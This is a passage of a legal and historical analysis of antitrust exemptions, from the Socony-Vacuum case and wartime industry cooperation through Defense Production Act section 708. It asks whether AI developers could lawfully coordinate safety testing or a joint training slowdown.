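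In July 1934 Ickes also wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of the oil company Socony-Vacuum, asking and authorising him to set up local committees to end price wars and "stabilize the price level". Ickes did not mention buying gasoline, and he reminded Arnott of the Act's rule against promoting monopoly. According to evidence the oil companies later offered, Arnott's lawyer told him that the letter was "not precisely an approval" but would protect him for all practical purposes.

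Early in 1935 Arnott's committees worked out their own buying programme, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940) describes. Each month the secretary of a refiners' association surveyed the distress gasoline available in the region around Oklahoma, usually 600 to 800 railway tank cars. Each large company chose one or more small refiners as its "dancing partners" and took responsibility for buying their surplus at the "fair going market price". Nobody signed a contract, and there was no evidence of a penalty for dropping out. The companies bought 757 tank cars in the first month, and prices rose over the spring.

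Officials knew at least the outline of the programme. In March 1935 the chairman of the government's petroleum board asked Arnott whether it violated the antitrust laws, and Arnott said he did not believe it did. In April Ickes warned him that agreements between suppliers might need specific approval, and offered to consider any that did. Arnott never applied for approval. The oil companies offered to prove that in mid-May the same chairman had asked Arnott to do for refiners in Pennsylvania what he had done for those further west. Two weeks later the Supreme Court decided *Schechter*. The companies met, decided to continue, and were still buying in 1936.

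A federal jury in Wisconsin convicted the companies under section 1. An appeals court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court reinstated the convictions in May 1940. It held that the companies had combined to raise prices, which is illegal per se even when companies do it by removing surplus supply without agreeing on a price list. The companies admitted that they lacked the formal approval needed for immunity. They wanted the jury to hear about official encouragement as evidence that their programme was reasonable, but under the per se rule, whether it was reasonable did not matter.

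The Court added that official encouragement could not have given the companies immunity either, because Congress had provided a specific way to obtain an exemption. Officials could not create another, even if they had known about the programme and "winked at" it or tacitly approved it. Otherwise "virtual volunteers" would be setting national policy in place of Congress and the people it had chosen. Even a properly approved programme would have lost its protection when the Recovery Act expired in June 1935, and the companies carried on for months after that.

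Fuel distributors then sued for treble damages. Appeals courts rejected several of their claims because the distributors had passed the higher prices on to their own customers. AI developers could not count on this defense against individual subscribers, who have no customers to pass higher prices on to.

*Socony* is the main reason an AI developer should not treat a friendly conversation with federal officials as permission to coordinate with competitors. David Sacks's public encouragement to OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would not protect an agreement between them. In later cases, the Supreme Court has allowed some criminal defendants to rely on an agency's official statement of what the law requires. That defense may help in a prosecution, but it does not stop customers from suing.

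### Jackson's letter: committees advise, officials decide

Less than a year after *Socony*, the government needed companies to cooperate again, this time to rearm. The Office of Production Management was directing rearmament, and Time reported in 1941 that many manufacturers feared Thurman Arnold when they tried to follow its lead. Arnold had helped to argue *Socony* for the government and ran its very active antitrust division.

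On 29 April 1941 the Attorney General, Robert Jackson, set out a procedure in letters to that office and to the agency responsible for prices. Hamilton, in *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*, reprints most of the text. Fowler Hamilton headed the antitrust division's national defence section, so he knew the procedure from the inside. It worked as follows:

1. The agency decides whether it needs an industry committee, which should represent the whole industry and not just its largest companies.
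2. The committee gathers information and makes recommendations. It may not set policy for the industry or pressure any company to comply with a government request.
3. The agency decides what the companies should do. If it wants a new type of action, such as dividing orders among them, it first clears the general plan with the Justice Department.
4. The agency sends its specific requests to the companies in writing, after its own general counsel has approved them.

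Jackson promised not to prosecute companies that followed these instructions in good faith. He kept the right to seek a court order against any practice that turned out to harm the public interest, if the companies continued it after a warning.

This procedure addressed most of what had gone wrong for the oil companies. Arnott's committees had designed the buying programme themselves and told officials about it afterwards, without getting written approval. Under Jackson's rules, a company could produce a written request from a named agency. But Jackson could speak only for the Justice Department. Because Congress had passed no exemption, his promise did not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

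Hamilton lists many kinds of plans that went through the procedure. Some, such as an arrangement for aircraft makers to license patents to one another, increased production. Others reduced the use of cork and tin, or the production of cars and certain types of steel. The army, the navy, and the agencies for oil, transport and agriculture adopted the same rules.

Arnold and Hamilton did not see the procedure as a retreat from antitrust enforcement. Arnold (1941), in *The Antitrust Laws in the Present Emergency*, called the Sherman Act the government's principal instrument for removing restraints on production. His division had found agreements that held back supplies of magnesium, military optical instruments and tungsten carbide, a very hard material used in machine tools. Some of the American companies involved had divided world markets with German ones before the war. Hamilton quoted a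 1940 article in *The Economist* that blamed Britain's shortage of tanks and aircraft partly on recruiting controllers from the industries they were to control. The article complained that these controllers were used to protecting established firms and underestimated what was possible, though it did not accuse them of disloyalty.

### Immunity by certificate

On 11 June 1942, the U.S. Congress gave companies much stronger protection than Jackson's promise when it passed an Act to bring small businesses into war production. Section 12 covered conduct that the chairman of the War Production Board, which had replaced the Office of Production Management, requested or approved in writing. If the chairman, after consulting the Attorney General, certified that the conduct was "requisite to the prosecution of the war", nobody could bring a prosecution or a civil action over it under the federal antitrust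 laws or the Federal Trade Commission Act.

Section 12 covered omissions as well as acts. A joint slowdown consists mostly of omissions, so a certificate could formally have protected one if the chairman had found that the war required it. The section did not mention state antitrust laws, which a modern version would need to address.

Section 12 also addressed the timing problem that the oil companies had faced. The chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time, but the withdrawal applied only to later conduct. When the section expired, companies would keep their protection for anything they had done under a certificate while it was in force. A change of government or the end of the war would therefore not turn past cooperation into a crime.

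In return, Congress required the Attorney General to publish every certificate in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and to report to Congress at least every 120 days. He could withhold the details of the underlying plan unless he thought the public interest called for publishing them. An AI arrangement would raise the same conflict between publicity and secrecy, since some details of how a model could cause harm are dangerous to publish.

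Industries that had been cooperating long before the war also wanted immunity. Competing railways worked out freight rates together through rate bureaus, which the Justice Department had been investigating. In 1943 the War Production Board certified the bureaus, giving them immunity. The railways wanted to keep this immunity after the war, and in 1948 Congress gave them a lasting exemption over President Truman's veto. Opponents of an AI waiver can fairly cite this as evidence that emergency relief tends to continue after the emergency ends. For defence cooperation generally, Congress chose weaker protection in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

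The government had a separate arrangement for cases over conduct that no official had approved. In March 1942 the Attorney General and the secretaries of war and the navy agreed, with President Roosevelt's approval, to postpone antitrust cases that would seriously interfere with war production, so that executives and engineers could stay at work instead of preparing for trial. The government could still prosecute later, and in October Congress suspended the time limit for antitrust prosecutions so that companies could not escape by waiting. Prosecutors had indicted General Electric over tungsten carbide in 1940, and the company stood trial after the war and was convicted in 1948.

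### Complaints about who ran the system

Many of the officials who dealt with industry came from it. The government needed people who understood steel or machine tools but could not match their salaries, so hundreds of executives worked for a dollar a year or for nothing while their companies continued to pay them.

In January 1942, a Senate committee led by Harry Truman attacked the government's use of executives on loan from industry. It argued that these executives naturally saw problems as their own industries did and were slow to demand changes that would hurt their employers, though it did not think most of them were dishonest. Robert Guthrie, who ran one of the War Production Board's branches, resigned that March and accused colleagues on loan from industry of delaying the switch from consumer goods to weapons. Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, defended the practice because he could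 not find enough experts any other way, and Truman let him continue it.

An agency supervising AI developers would face a similar choice. Many people who understand frontier training work for the developers or own shares in them. Jackson's procedure left decisions to officials, but that offers little reassurance if the official expects to return to one of the companies in a year.

Small firms complained that large companies were getting most of the defence work. In July 1941 the Office of Production Management reported that 56 corporations held almost three-quarters of defence contracts by value. Large companies were easier for officials to deal with, and their executives were more likely to have joined the government. That September Roosevelt created a division to spread the work, and the Justice Department extended Jackson's procedure so that small manufacturers could combine their factories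 to bid for contracts that none could handle alone.

The 1942 Act went further by creating a Smaller War Plants Corporation, with $150 million in capital to lend money, buy equipment and take on contracts that it could divide among small firms. Congress accepted that the government might have to pay small factories more per item. The results were modest. In *Economic Concentration and World War II* (1946), the corporation reported that 100 companies had received about two-thirds of the value of the main wartime contracts. It is hard to tell how much of this concentration came from industry committees, because large companies also had more of the factories the military needed.

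### Synthetic rubber

The United States bought nearly all its rubber from South-East Asia, and Japan's advance in the months after Pearl Harbor cut off most of the supply. American companies knew how to make synthetic rubber, but each held only part of the knowledge. Standard Oil of New Jersey controlled important patents on Buna rubber, a type suitable for tyres, through its dealings with the German chemical company IG Farben. The tyre companies had their own processes and experience.

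On 19 December 1941 the companies that owned the patents pooled them in the Rubber Reserve Company, which the government had set up the year before. Time magazine credited the agreement largely to nudges from the Justice Department. The Polymer Science Learning Center names the participants as Standard Oil, Goodyear, B. F. Goodrich, Firestone and U. S. Rubber, and says it was the first time that so many American companies had agreed to share trade secrets. In March 1942 the government and the industry agreed on a common recipe. The tyre companies then designed and ran factories that the government owned.

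The companies had no statutory immunity when they signed the agreement, because Congress did not pass section 12 for another six months. They were still fairly safe, because a government company was a party to the exchange and prosecutors had pushed for it. The Justice Department also used the threat of litigation to widen access to the technology. In March 1942 it settled an antitrust case over Standard's dealings with IG Farben, and Standard agreed to license its patents without charge for the rest of the war.

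The pool was slow to produce rubber. Early in 1942 Jesse Jones, the official in charge, told Congress that his target of 400,000 tons a year by mid-1943 would slip to the end of 1943, and that he had signed contracts for less than half that amount. Production of synthetic rubber then grew from a few thousand tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. The companies could not have done this by sharing patents alone, because they also relied on the government to pay for the factories, take the commercial risk and buy the rubber.

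The companies also pooled their knowledge late. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (Field, 2023) argues that the shortage reduced manufacturing productivity and hurt the country's military capability, although many people had foreseen the danger. If the companies had shared their knowledge in 1939, the government would still have needed to build the factories, but it could have started with a better idea of what to build.

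### Penicillin

British scientists had shown by 1941 that penicillin could cure serious infections, but they could not produce much of it because the mould yielded only tiny amounts. In March 1942, American doctors used about half of the US supply on one patient. Government scientists in Illinois found better ways to grow the mould and passed their results to manufacturers.

Merck and Squibb also began to work with each other in February 1942, and Pfizer joined them in September, after the government had opened the way with antitrust agreements, according to Bio Based Press' *Chemistry vs. bacteria, # 22. 'America First'*. Section 12 did not yet exist in February, so Merck and Squibb can have had at most a promise then that the Justice Department would not prosecute them.

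In 1943 the War Production Board took over the effort to expand penicillin production and brought in 21 companies. Albert Elder, who coordinated it, asked them to share what they learned about manufacturing. He thought one producer might find an improvement large enough that, if every factory adopted it, the country could quickly meet its entire need. Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021) reports that Merck, Pfizer and Squibb were reluctant to share everything because they had spent heavily on their methods and expected to compete after the war.

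The companies and the government also exchanged research on how to make penicillin chemically, without the mould, and had to decide who could see it. Correspondence described in Wellcome Collection's *MRC/IC(P)/TRC Collaboration* (1943) includes a proposal that Merck and Squibb stop exchanging findings privately with a group of British drug companies. All findings would instead go through the Medical Research Council, a British government body, which would distribute them only to chemists who had accepted the scheme's rules. An outside body could handle AI developers' safety findings in the same way.

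American penicillin production rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 1.7 trillion in 1944 and 6.8 trillion in 1945. A unit is a tiny measure of the drug's strength, and one patient might need hundreds of thousands. Nearly all of this penicillin came from mould grown in ever larger tanks, and the biggest companies were keeping some of their tank methods secret. Chemists learned a great deal about the molecule but found no practical way to synthesise it during the war. Sharing alone therefore cannot explain the increase. Companies also had a strong reason to improve their own tanks, and the government was buying everything they could make.

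The rubber and penicillin programmes are good precedents for pooled safety work, although its output is less visible than theirs. In both programmes, companies combined their knowledge to make more of a product, so customers gained directly. Developers that pooled safety work could still point to safer models or cheaper testing. Neither programme provides much support for a joint slowdown.

### The order to stop making cars

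The closest wartime parallel to a complete pause is the end of civilian car production in 1942, which did not depend on an agreement among the carmakers. The government had tried cooperation first. In the spring of 1941 the carmakers agreed with the Office of Production Management to make about 20% fewer cars in the next model year, under one of the plans that passed through Jackson's procedure. That cut soon looked too small, and in August the government invited eighteen makers of vehicles and parts to Washington to discuss further reductions. By the winter it was setting much deeper cuts.

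After Pearl Harbor the government stopped bargaining over percentages. It froze car sales on 1 January 1942. Papers Past's *Halt in Manufacture* records that three weeks later Nelson ordered companies to stop making passenger cars and light trucks at the start of February, regardless of existing contracts. More than 400 car dealers had objected to a House committee, and Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942) reports that the starting date moved back from 15 January. The dealers won a short delay, but companies still had to comply. Carmakers did not resume civilian production until the summer of 1945.

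General Motors did not have to rely on a promise from Ford, because the same order bound both companies. Neither needed antitrust immunity for obeying it. Congress had given the President power to allocate scarce materials, and had protected companies from damages if obeying his orders forced them to break a contract. The carmakers could still advise officials on how to carry out the change, because the government had made the decision. A similar order would give AI developers the assurance they want about one another, at least within the United States. But Congress would have to give an official the power to issue it, and that official would have to accept the blame if it proved a mistake.

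Companies would probably have to bear the cost themselves. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close, hoping that their miners would move to mining copper and other metals needed for the war. The mine owners later sought compensation, arguing that the government had in effect taken their property, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). The Court reasoned that the government had not occupied or used the mines, and that in wartime it could order the owners to stop digging without compensating them.

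## Setting up a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the President make companies put defence contracts first. Under section 708, however, federal officials bring competitors together to negotiate a voluntary agreement, and companies that follow it have a defence if someone sues them under antitrust law. Without a new statute, this is the strongest protection AI developers could get for acting together.

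### From the finding to the first meeting

Under section 708 (U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*), the process starts with a finding that conditions exist which "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to programmes that prepare for it. The word "may" sets a low bar. In June 2026 President Trump made such a finding about munitions. It was two sentences long and cited limited production capacity and fragile supply chains (Federal Register, 2026). Officials described this as a way for defence companies to cooperate where antitrust law might otherwise stop them (The Washington Times, 2026).

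Courts seldom second-guess such findings. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to review a decision that Congress had left to the President's discretion. But a company using the defence must show that the government approved its agreement as section 708 requires, so a plaintiff could still argue that the agreement was unrelated to national defence.

The President can delegate the work only to someone in a Senate-confirmed office, such as a cabinet secretary. A White House adviser such as David Sacks does not qualify. The regulations call the delegated official the sponsor. Before consulting any company, the sponsor must get the Attorney General's approval to do so, and must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days ahead.

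AI developers need to be careful about this sequence because they have already been talking to one another. The defence covers negotiations only when they concern an agreement that the President initiated. A later agreement would not protect the working-group meetings that the *Buist* plaintiffs describe. Developers can lobby the government to start the process, but they should discuss the agreement's terms only in the official meetings.

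The law lets an agreement's sponsor skip the ten-day consultation if an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure" and the President personally determines that the specific agreement is necessary. The sponsor still needs the Attorney General's approval. This exception might apply after an AI system had shut down part of the power grid, but it would not apply if there were only a warning that a system could do so.

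The sponsor also needs procedural rules that the Attorney General has approved. An agency normally proposes rules, takes public comments and then publishes a final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Department of Energy moved faster for an agreement on nuclear fuel. It invoked an exception for "urgent and compelling circumstances", published temporary rules (*Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act*, 2025) on 25 August 2025 and took comments during the 30 days before they took effect.

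Negotiations can then begin. The sponsor announces each meeting in the *Federal Register* at least seven days ahead and chairs it. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC must attend. The public may send in views. The public may also attend, unless the sponsor finds that the discussion falls under one of the ten exemptions in the federal open-meetings law, such as those for classified information and trade secrets.

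The chair sends a verbatim transcript of the meeting to the Attorney General and the FTC, and the public can ask to see it. Officials may withhold only classified material, information that another statute keeps secret, and trade secrets or confidential business information. They can close a meeting for other reasons too, but those reasons don't allow them to withhold the transcript. A federal court in Washington can order them to release anything they withhold improperly. Before a developer describes a way around its model's safeguards, its lawyers should know which of the three exemptions would cover the description.

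### Approval, supervision and expiry

The agreement takes effect only after two written decisions. The sponsor must certify that the agreement is necessary to help provide for the national defence and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that the same purpose could not reasonably be achieved through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement, and must publish this finding.

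The Justice Department can stop an agreement by refusing to approve the consultation, the rules or the agreement itself, but the FTC has no veto.

Companies can put the details in a plan of action, a documented method for carrying out an existing agreement. Each plan needs its own certification and finding. For example, AI developers might sign a general agreement on testing and decide in a later plan what happens when a model fails a particular test. This would let them start testing while officials considered the harder question of a pause.

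Once the agreement is in effect, participants must keep their records and let the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC inspect them. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The participants must also be "reasonably representative" of their industry or a segment of it, so the three leading laboratories could not easily write terms for everyone else.

An agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General repeat their certification and finding. Either of them can end or change it in writing at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC. From then on, the defence covers only what companies did before the agreement was ended or changed.

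This would make a joint slowdown awkward to end. Once the government ended the agreement, the developers could not safely agree to resume training on the same date. Each would have to choose its own date and would have a strong reason to go first. The agreement should therefore set out in advance the steps for ending a pause, and the developers should finish them while the defence still applies.

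### What a company must prove

The defence applies to civil and criminal cases under the federal antitrust laws, the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition, and "any similar law of any State". It therefore covers private suits for treble damages and suits by state attorneys general, neither of which Jackson's 1941 promise could stop.

The company, which has the burden of proof, must show that:

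- it acted to develop an agreement that the President had initiated, or to carry out one that the government had approved;
- it complied with section 708 and the regulations under it;
- it followed the terms of the agreement, and any step it took to carry the agreement out was within its scope;
- the President or the sponsor authorised and actively supervised the agreement.

Negotiations can qualify even if the government never approves the result. The requirement of active supervision is riskier for companies, because they could lose the defence if officials fail to supervise properly. The Supreme Court uses a similar phrase in cases about businesses that states have exempted from antitrust law. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), it held that two states had not actively supervised title insurers' prices. Officials could reject the prices, but at most they checked the arithmetic in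 some filings.

A court might apply the same standard to section 708. If it did, officials who attended every meeting of an AI agreement but could not understand a training log would provide little protection. The sponsor would need engineers who could judge whether a model had failed a test and whether a pause was still necessary.

A company that proves all this still loses the defence if its opponent shows that it acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". The statute puts the burden of proving that purpose on the opponent, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) says the company must show that it had no such purpose. An internal email about using a pause to delay a rival's launch would be valuable evidence for a plaintiff.

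The wording of the defence creates another problem for a slowdown. Until 1991 it covered any "act or omission to act", but it now covers any "action taken". A pause consists largely of omissions, so a plaintiff could argue that Congress no longer protects it. The developers would probably win, because another part of section 708 ends protection for any later "act or omission", which implies that the defence covered omissions until then. A careful drafter would still require positive steps, such as shutting down a training run and sending the sponsor proof.

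The defence probably does not cover state consumer-protection laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators consider these laws "similar" to antitrust laws, but finds this hard to reconcile with the definition in section 708, which leaves out unfair or deceptive practices. Subscribers who could not sue over the agreement might therefore still sue a developer for advertising regular upgrades after secretly agreeing to delay them.

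Section 708 also contains a defence against suits for breach of contract. Suppose a developer has promised to buy a large amount of computing power and no longer needs it because of a pause. The developer has a defence if the breach resulted mainly from action "taken during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement, although it must still limit the supplier's losses as far as possible, perhaps by finding another buyer. The section does not define an emergency, so if developers paused as a precaution, before anything had gone wrong, a supplier could argue that there was no emergency.

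Officials often call this protection "immunity", as the Department of Energy does in its rules. The statute also uses that word in a few places, but it gives companies only the defence.

### How Congress changed the protection

The protection was much stronger at first. In 1950 Congress exempted companies from antitrust law for anything the President asked them to do under a voluntary agreement. It later limited the exemption to agreements on military equipment bought by the Defense Department, and removed that limit in 1969.

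In 1975 Congress replaced the exemption with a defence and added most of the present procedure, including the public meetings, the transcripts and the Attorney General's finding. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate report acknowledged that companies needed protection but said any exemption from antitrust law should be narrow.

The present defence dates from 1991, when Congress added the burden of proof and the requirement of active supervision. Congress also dropped the 1975 version's requirement that a company act in good faith, and added the exception for companies that set out to violate antitrust law.

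Congress relaxed section 708 in 2009. It extended the life of an agreement from two years to five and added the shortcut for damaged infrastructure. It also changed what agreements could be for. Section 708 had described their purpose as defending the country through preparedness programmes and through expanding production beyond essential civilian needs, and Congress replaced this with "to help provide for the national defense".

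### Whether AI safety counts as national defence

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of national defence, which covers programmes for military and energy production, military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". The definition also includes some emergency preparation and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Under the Act, critical infrastructure can be physical or "cyber-based", as long as losing it would badly damage national security, the economy or public health.

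Some pooled safety work fits this definition well. Developers help protect critical infrastructure if they test whether their models can break into the control systems of power stations and tell one another how to prevent it. The Hugging Face attack makes that danger more credible, though the company itself may not count as critical infrastructure. Testing whether models can help with biological weapons probably fits too, because the Act treats preventing terrorist attacks as homeland security. Research on whether chatbots flatter their users would be much harder to include.

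Pooled safety work may instead fail to qualify under section 708 because the Attorney General must find that its purpose cannot reasonably be achieved without an agreement. Developers already do some of this work without one, such as the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's public models. The companies could reply that fear of a suit for treble damages might stop them from letting a rival test an unreleased model or discussing when it will be ready. An agreement limited to such sensitive exchanges would be easier to justify than one that also covered work developers already do.

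The Attorney General could easily find that AI developers would not slow down together without an agreement, but it is less clear that a joint slowdown counts as national defence.

Opponents can start with the title of section 708, but it is a weak argument. The title refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply", and an agreement to develop less looks like the reverse of expansion. However, the Supreme Court held in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1947) that a title cannot limit the plain meaning of a statute, and this title lists preparedness separately from production. Opponents can also cite the regulations of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General provisions*, which still describe voluntary agreements in the language about production that Congress removed in 2009.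 But a regulation cannot restore words that Congress has repealed.

Supporters can add that Congress has known that section 708 was used for restraint. During the Korean War, lenders agreed under it to limit credit for less essential purposes. Congress banned further agreements of that kind in 1952 but lifted the ban in 1969. The requirement to consider less anticompetitive alternatives also shows that Congress expected some agreements to restrict competition. Supporters would say that if a model could disable a power grid, keeping it off the market until its safeguards work protects the grid.

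The opponents' better argument comes from the rest of the Act. Its opening declaration says that national security depends on the ability of American industry to supply materials and services for defence and to respond to disasters. Most of the definition concerns building or supplying something. An agreement to hold back a technology that the military itself uses would fit poorly with this focus on production and supply, especially if Chinese developers continued.

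The executive branch has also used section 708 to support faster AI development. The Department of Energy justified its rules on nuclear fuel partly by citing a "global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and the electricity that AI data centres will need. A President could still conclude that some models are too dangerous to release yet, but a plaintiff would quote the department's justification, and the Attorney General would have to explain why the country needs more electricity for AI but less AI development.

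Supporters might point out that Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) mentions one administration's use of the Act to speed up deliveries of baby formula. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that an "ever-expanding definition" lets administrations of both parties subsidise industries they favour.

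These examples may not help much in an antitrust case. When a President subsidises a factory, few people can show enough harm to sue. Millions of paying subscribers could claim that a joint slowdown harmed them, and the chance of treble damages would attract lawyers. The judge would also decide what "national defence" means without having to accept an agency's view, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts generally read exemptions from antitrust law narrowly.

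Congress has also widened the definition of national defence, adding emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. Opponents can argue that neither change would have been necessary if the definition already covered every serious danger. Supporters would answer that the 2003 change gave them most of what they need.

The narrow pause that would do best under ordinary antitrust law therefore has a reasonable case here too, if the failed test concerned attacks on infrastructure or help for terrorists. A general limit on computing power, or on how quickly AI may improve AI, would be much harder to fit within the definition. Its supporters would have to argue that rapid progress itself threatens the country's defences, which experts dispute and government policy has so far contradicted.

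### Which department could sponsor it

A 2012 executive order delegated the President's powers under section 708 to the heads of several departments. The President can change these delegations with another order. In September 2026, President Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

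FEMA issued general rules for voluntary agreements in 1981. The Department of Energy records that five other departments, including Commerce and Defense, concurred in them.

| Department | Connection to AI | Position under section 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models | Received broad powers over materials and services in 2012; concurred in FEMA's rules |
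| Homeland Security | Protects critical infrastructure and includes FEMA | FEMA has general rules and has sponsored an agreement before |
| War (formerly Defense) | Uses AI in military systems | Has a new finding and delegation, but the finding concerns munitions; concurred in FEMA's rules |
| Energy | Runs national laboratories with large computers and experts on nuclear weapons | Has its own rules from 2025, but its powers concern energy |

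The Commerce Department looks like the best sponsor because it already has staff who test AI models. Its main problem is FEMA's rules, which put the sponsor under the "direction and control" of FEMA's administrator (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). They also require FEMA to approve the sponsor's certification before it reaches the Attorney General (Code of Federal Regulations, *Developing voluntary agreements*), so a disaster agency could veto an agreement about AI training.

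Commerce could avoid this by writing its own rules, as Energy did. This would also reduce the risk in court, where a company has to prove that it complied with the regulations and a plaintiff would look for any conflict between an AI agreement and the 1981 rules. Commerce should also ask the President for a finding about AI instead of relying on the 2012 order. Energy argued that the President had "effectively" made the finding it needed in an order on nuclear power, and a plaintiff could dispute that.

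Homeland Security would be a better choice if the agreement dealt mainly with attacks on infrastructure. The War Department is a poor sponsor for a slowdown because it buys from the developers and wants better models. Even with a willing sponsor, preparation may take a long time. Defense Daily reports that the administration spent nine months preparing the department's munitions project.

### Section 708 does not expire with the rest of the Act

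Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but Congress exempted section 708 and three other provisions. Section 708 remained law when the Act's other main powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

A lapse could still cause trouble for an agreement, because the definition of national defence is in a different section, which does expire. A court would probably keep using the old definition, since Congress had it in mind when it wrote section 708, but companies would have to make that argument. The exception that let the Department of Energy issue its rules quickly also expires.

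A 1975 provision, printed in the U.S. Code in a note to section 708, might raise a harder question for the companies. Under that provision, the Act gives no immunity for conduct after "the expiration or repeal of the Defense Production Act". A plaintiff could argue that the Act has expired once most of it has lapsed. The better reading is that an Act with four permanent provisions has not expired, and any other reading would make the exemption for section 708 almost pointless. Even so, cautious developers might remember *Socony* and suspend joint work during a lapse.

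### Where reauthorisation stands

In December 2025 Congress extended the expiring parts of the Act to 30 September 2026. A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) would move that date to 11 December 2026. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports that President Trump signed the stopgap law, which runs to the same date, on 2 September. At the end of October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecast either a large legislative package before the end of the year or another short extension, perhaps into early 2027.

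The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 on 15 April 2026, but nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August. It would extend the expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. It would also bar the President from requiring companies to prioritise contracts except during a declared emergency or disaster, and would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence.

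The bill mentions AI only in passing. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how AI and other technologies affect national defence, but it would not add AI safety to the definition. It would renumber section 708 as section 308, and the Congressional Research Service lists no change to how voluntary agreements work.

Supporters of a joint slowdown could ask Congress to amend the bill to define national defence to include protection against dangerous AI capabilities, and to state that a voluntary agreement may limit development. These changes would remove their biggest legal doubt. Even then, the Attorney General would have to find that nothing less anticompetitive would work, and the developers would have to volunteer.

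## What Defense Production Act agreements have done in practice

Officials use voluntary agreements far less than the Defense Production Act's other powers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Defense Production Act* that seven departments put about 2.5 million government orders ahead of companies' other work in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. Over the same period, they used only three voluntary agreements, two of which dated from the 1980s and 1990s.

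The table lists the main agreements since 1950, along with the munitions project, which is still at an early stage.

| Purpose | Sponsor | Members | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making weapons for the Korean War | The armed services | Makers of tanks, shells, trucks and other equipment | From 1950–51 |
| Restraining credit | Federal Reserve | Banks, insurers and other lenders | March 1951 to spring 1952 |
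| Supplying Europe with oil during the Suez crisis | Interior Department and Office of Defense Mobilization | 15 oil companies | Planned in August 1956, used until spring 1957 |
| Providing ships and tankers in a war | Transportation Department | Shipping companies | Since the 1980s and 1990s |
| Supplying medical goods in a pandemic | FEMA | Invited manufacturers and distributors | Five-year term from August 2020 |
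| Expanding the supply of nuclear fuel | Energy Department | Domestic nuclear companies | Updated version approved in April 2026 |
| Expanding the supply of munitions | War Department | None announced | Presidential finding in June 2026 |

### Weapons makers in the Korean War

The government approved 30 voluntary agreements within a year of the Act's passage, according to *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements* (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020). The paper mentions agreements with makers of tanks, artillery shells and tactical trucks.

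The army often ordered the same weapon from several companies, some of which had never made it before. Their engineers met in "integration committees" under army supervision, where they compared production methods and helped one another through shortages of parts. The companies had little opportunity to exploit the public, because the government was the only customer and attended the meetings.

These committees are a good precedent for pooled safety work. Companies told their rivals how they had solved production problems, while the army, as the buyer, still decided how many tanks it wanted. AI developers sell mainly to private customers, however, so their sponsor would have to protect the interests of people who do not take part in the meetings.

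In the 1950 Act, Congress directed the Attorney General to investigate whether the defence programme was strengthening monopolies or injuring small business. His surveys covered the whole programme, including contract awards, so it is hard to tell from them what effects the agreements themselves had.

### Lenders that agreed to lend less

The Voluntary Credit Restraint Program is the closest precedent under section 708 for a joint slowdown. Prices rose quickly after the Korean War began, partly because companies and households borrowed to stock up before goods ran short. A bank that turned such borrowers away would have lost them to its competitors. The Federal Reserve therefore drew up common guidelines with associations of banks, insurers and investment houses. The Attorney General approved the programme, and it began in March 1951.

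Under the guidelines, lenders asked what the borrower would do with the money. They could still finance defence production and essential goods, but they were supposed to refuse loans for speculation, hoarding stock or buying existing companies. A national committee of lenders, chaired by a Federal Reserve governor, issued guidance on particular types of loan. Lenders could take doubtful cases to regional committees, but each lender made the final decision itself. The programme did not limit how much any lender could lend.

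The growth of business lending slowed in 1951, but the programme may have contributed little to this. In the month the programme began, the Federal Reserve stopped holding down interest rates on government debt, which made borrowing more expensive. Inflation had also begun to ease.

The programme also caused political trouble. Its guidance covered state and local borrowing and discouraged lenders from financing bonuses for veterans. The Federal Reserve suspended it in the spring of 1952, shortly before Congress banned further agreements of this kind.

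Supporters of a joint slowdown can fairly cite the lenders' agreement as a case in which the government approved competitors supplying less of something. But the lenders agreed on guidelines, whereas AI developers would want firm commitments they could check. The lenders also had the original exemption from antitrust law, which was stronger than today's defence.

### Oil for Europe in 1956

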